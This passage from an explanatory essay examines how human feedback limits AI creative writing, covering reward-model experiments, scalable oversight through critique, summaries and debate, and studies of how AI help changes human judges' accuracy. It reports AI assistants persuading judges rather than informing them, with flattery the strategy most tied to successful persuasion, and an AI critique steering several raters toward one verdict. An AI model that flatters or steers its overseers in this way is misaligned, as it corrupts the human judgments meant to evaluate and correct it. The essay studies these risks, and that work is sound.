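For the test on real human preferences, he trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The extra signal was the probability another small language model assigned to each answer. With human preferences alone, the reward models picked the preferred answer between 39.9% and 44.1% of the time. The best mixtures of human preferences and the extra signal reached between 44.0% and 46.5%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. With 8,000 training pairs, all three models did slightly better without the extra signal.

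On a set of school mathematics problems, adding a non-human signal raised accuracy from 69.6% to as much as 100%, but that signal was a check of the final answer against the answer key. On programming problems, software tests alone identified the correct program every time. An equal mixture of tests and human-trained scores was right 48.1% of the time, the same as the human-trained scores alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the lack of improvement to how he rescaled the two signals before combining them.

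This single-author conference paper doesn't test a creative task, and its successes can't easily carry over to one, because a program can't look up whether a ghost story is frightening. The closest thing to an answer key would be how the story's actual audience responded, such as whether people slept with the lights on. Those responses could correct for a hired reader's preference for gore, but they would still be human feedback.

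### Helping people to judge

If the ceiling depends on what judges can recognise, a developer could try to raise it by helping the judges. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they struggle to assess alone. An AI might criticise a novel or summarise its chapters before a person scores it, or argue with another AI about which of two novels is better.

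Criticism is most useful when the reader can check it. If an AI points out that a character who dies in chapter 3 is alive in chapter 28, a reader can check both chapters in a couple of minutes. A claim that the ending feels unearned is harder to check, and a reader may accept it because it sounds like something a good critic would say.

Replacing two novels with 2,000-word summaries would cut the reading time from twelve hours to sixteen minutes, but the reader would be judging, in Silver and Sutton's terms, the recipe instead of the cake. A reader might spot a hole in the plot from a summary but couldn't tell whether the prose is any good. The summary of a detective novel also gives away the murderer, so the book itself can no longer surprise the reader.

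The clearest recent measurements of how AI helps judges involve factual questions, where researchers can check whether the judge ended up right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. They answered once, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and then answered again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so the debate took only a few minutes to read.

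The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points and could still be no better than guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers deliberately gave about half of the judges a false belief about the topic at the start. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best results came from several judges whose votes were weighted differently, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

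Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had less success with simpler kinds of help in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They told people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and showed some of them arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In a separate experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

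Earlier research had been more optimistic, so Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data. They found that people had probably contributed knowledge missing from the models of the time. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A reader's own response to a story may be an exception, since no model can judge better than the reader whether she laughed.

An AI assistant might persuade judges instead of informing them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for a particular answer. Those who found out the correct answer after each conversation learned to distrust an assistant that kept giving wrong advice, and it then persuaded them only 21% of the time. Those who never found out were persuaded 48% of the time, and a consistently wrong assistant was about as persuasive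 to them as a consistently right one.

Someone judging fiction is in the second group, because nobody can reveal the correct answer after each pair of stories. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. An assistant that praised readers' taste might therefore influence their verdicts more than one that told them something useful about the stories.

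Giving judges help can also make them agree when they shouldn't. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one paper, and different reviewers might have agreed anyway. But if the critique made the ratings more similar, a developer who averaged them would mostly be counting the AI's assessment four times.

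An AI critique is therefore less likely to do harm if people give their own verdict first, as Carro and colleagues' judges did. The developer can then see who changed their mind. If nearly everyone moves towards the story the assistant defends, even when researchers chose that story at random, the assistant is steering the judges rather than helping them notice more in the stories.

### Better than people can judge

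A chess program plays better than people can judge if its moves look wrong to every expert and it wins anyway. If the quality of a novel consists in how people respond to it, a novel has no equivalent of winning that is independent of its readers.

One answer is that later audiences may value work that present ones don't, as happened with *Moby-Dick*. A system might write something that today's judges would reject and readers in 2060 would love. In that case, "better than people can judge" means better than people can judge now, and somebody could eventually find out whether the claim was true.

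The system would still need a way to learn what later readers will like, and comparisons by present-day readers would steer it away from that. A developer could train it on pairs of old books that sold equally badly at first, where one is still read and the other is forgotten. With enough pairs, it might learn what first readers tend to miss. But there would be few examples, and what readers missed in 1851 may be very different from what they miss now.

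Later approval may also be a poor test of whether the work was better. In the Music Lab experiment with inverted rankings, false popularity became real for most of the songs. An AI company that filled every bookshop with a new kind of novel might likewise lead readers to enjoy it. Those readers could check their new taste only against their own enjoyment, whereas people who adopted AlphaZero's ideas could test them by seeing whether they won games.

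The other answer is that the phrase "better than its judges" is meaningless. If a novel's quality consists in how people respond to it, a novel that no reader will ever appreciate can't be a masterpiece. Someone who thinks quality is independent of readers can consistently say that a novel is better than people will ever be able to tell, but no human feedback could support that claim.

Even if the phrase has no content, a system could be better than its judges in every way a developer is likely to care about. It could write books that move people more than any human author's do, since readers can report how much a book moves them. It could also predict responses better than a judge can, including how the judge will feel about a book a year later. To test this, a developer could ask readers and the system to predict which of two novels the readers will still be recommending after a year, then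 ask the readers a year later.
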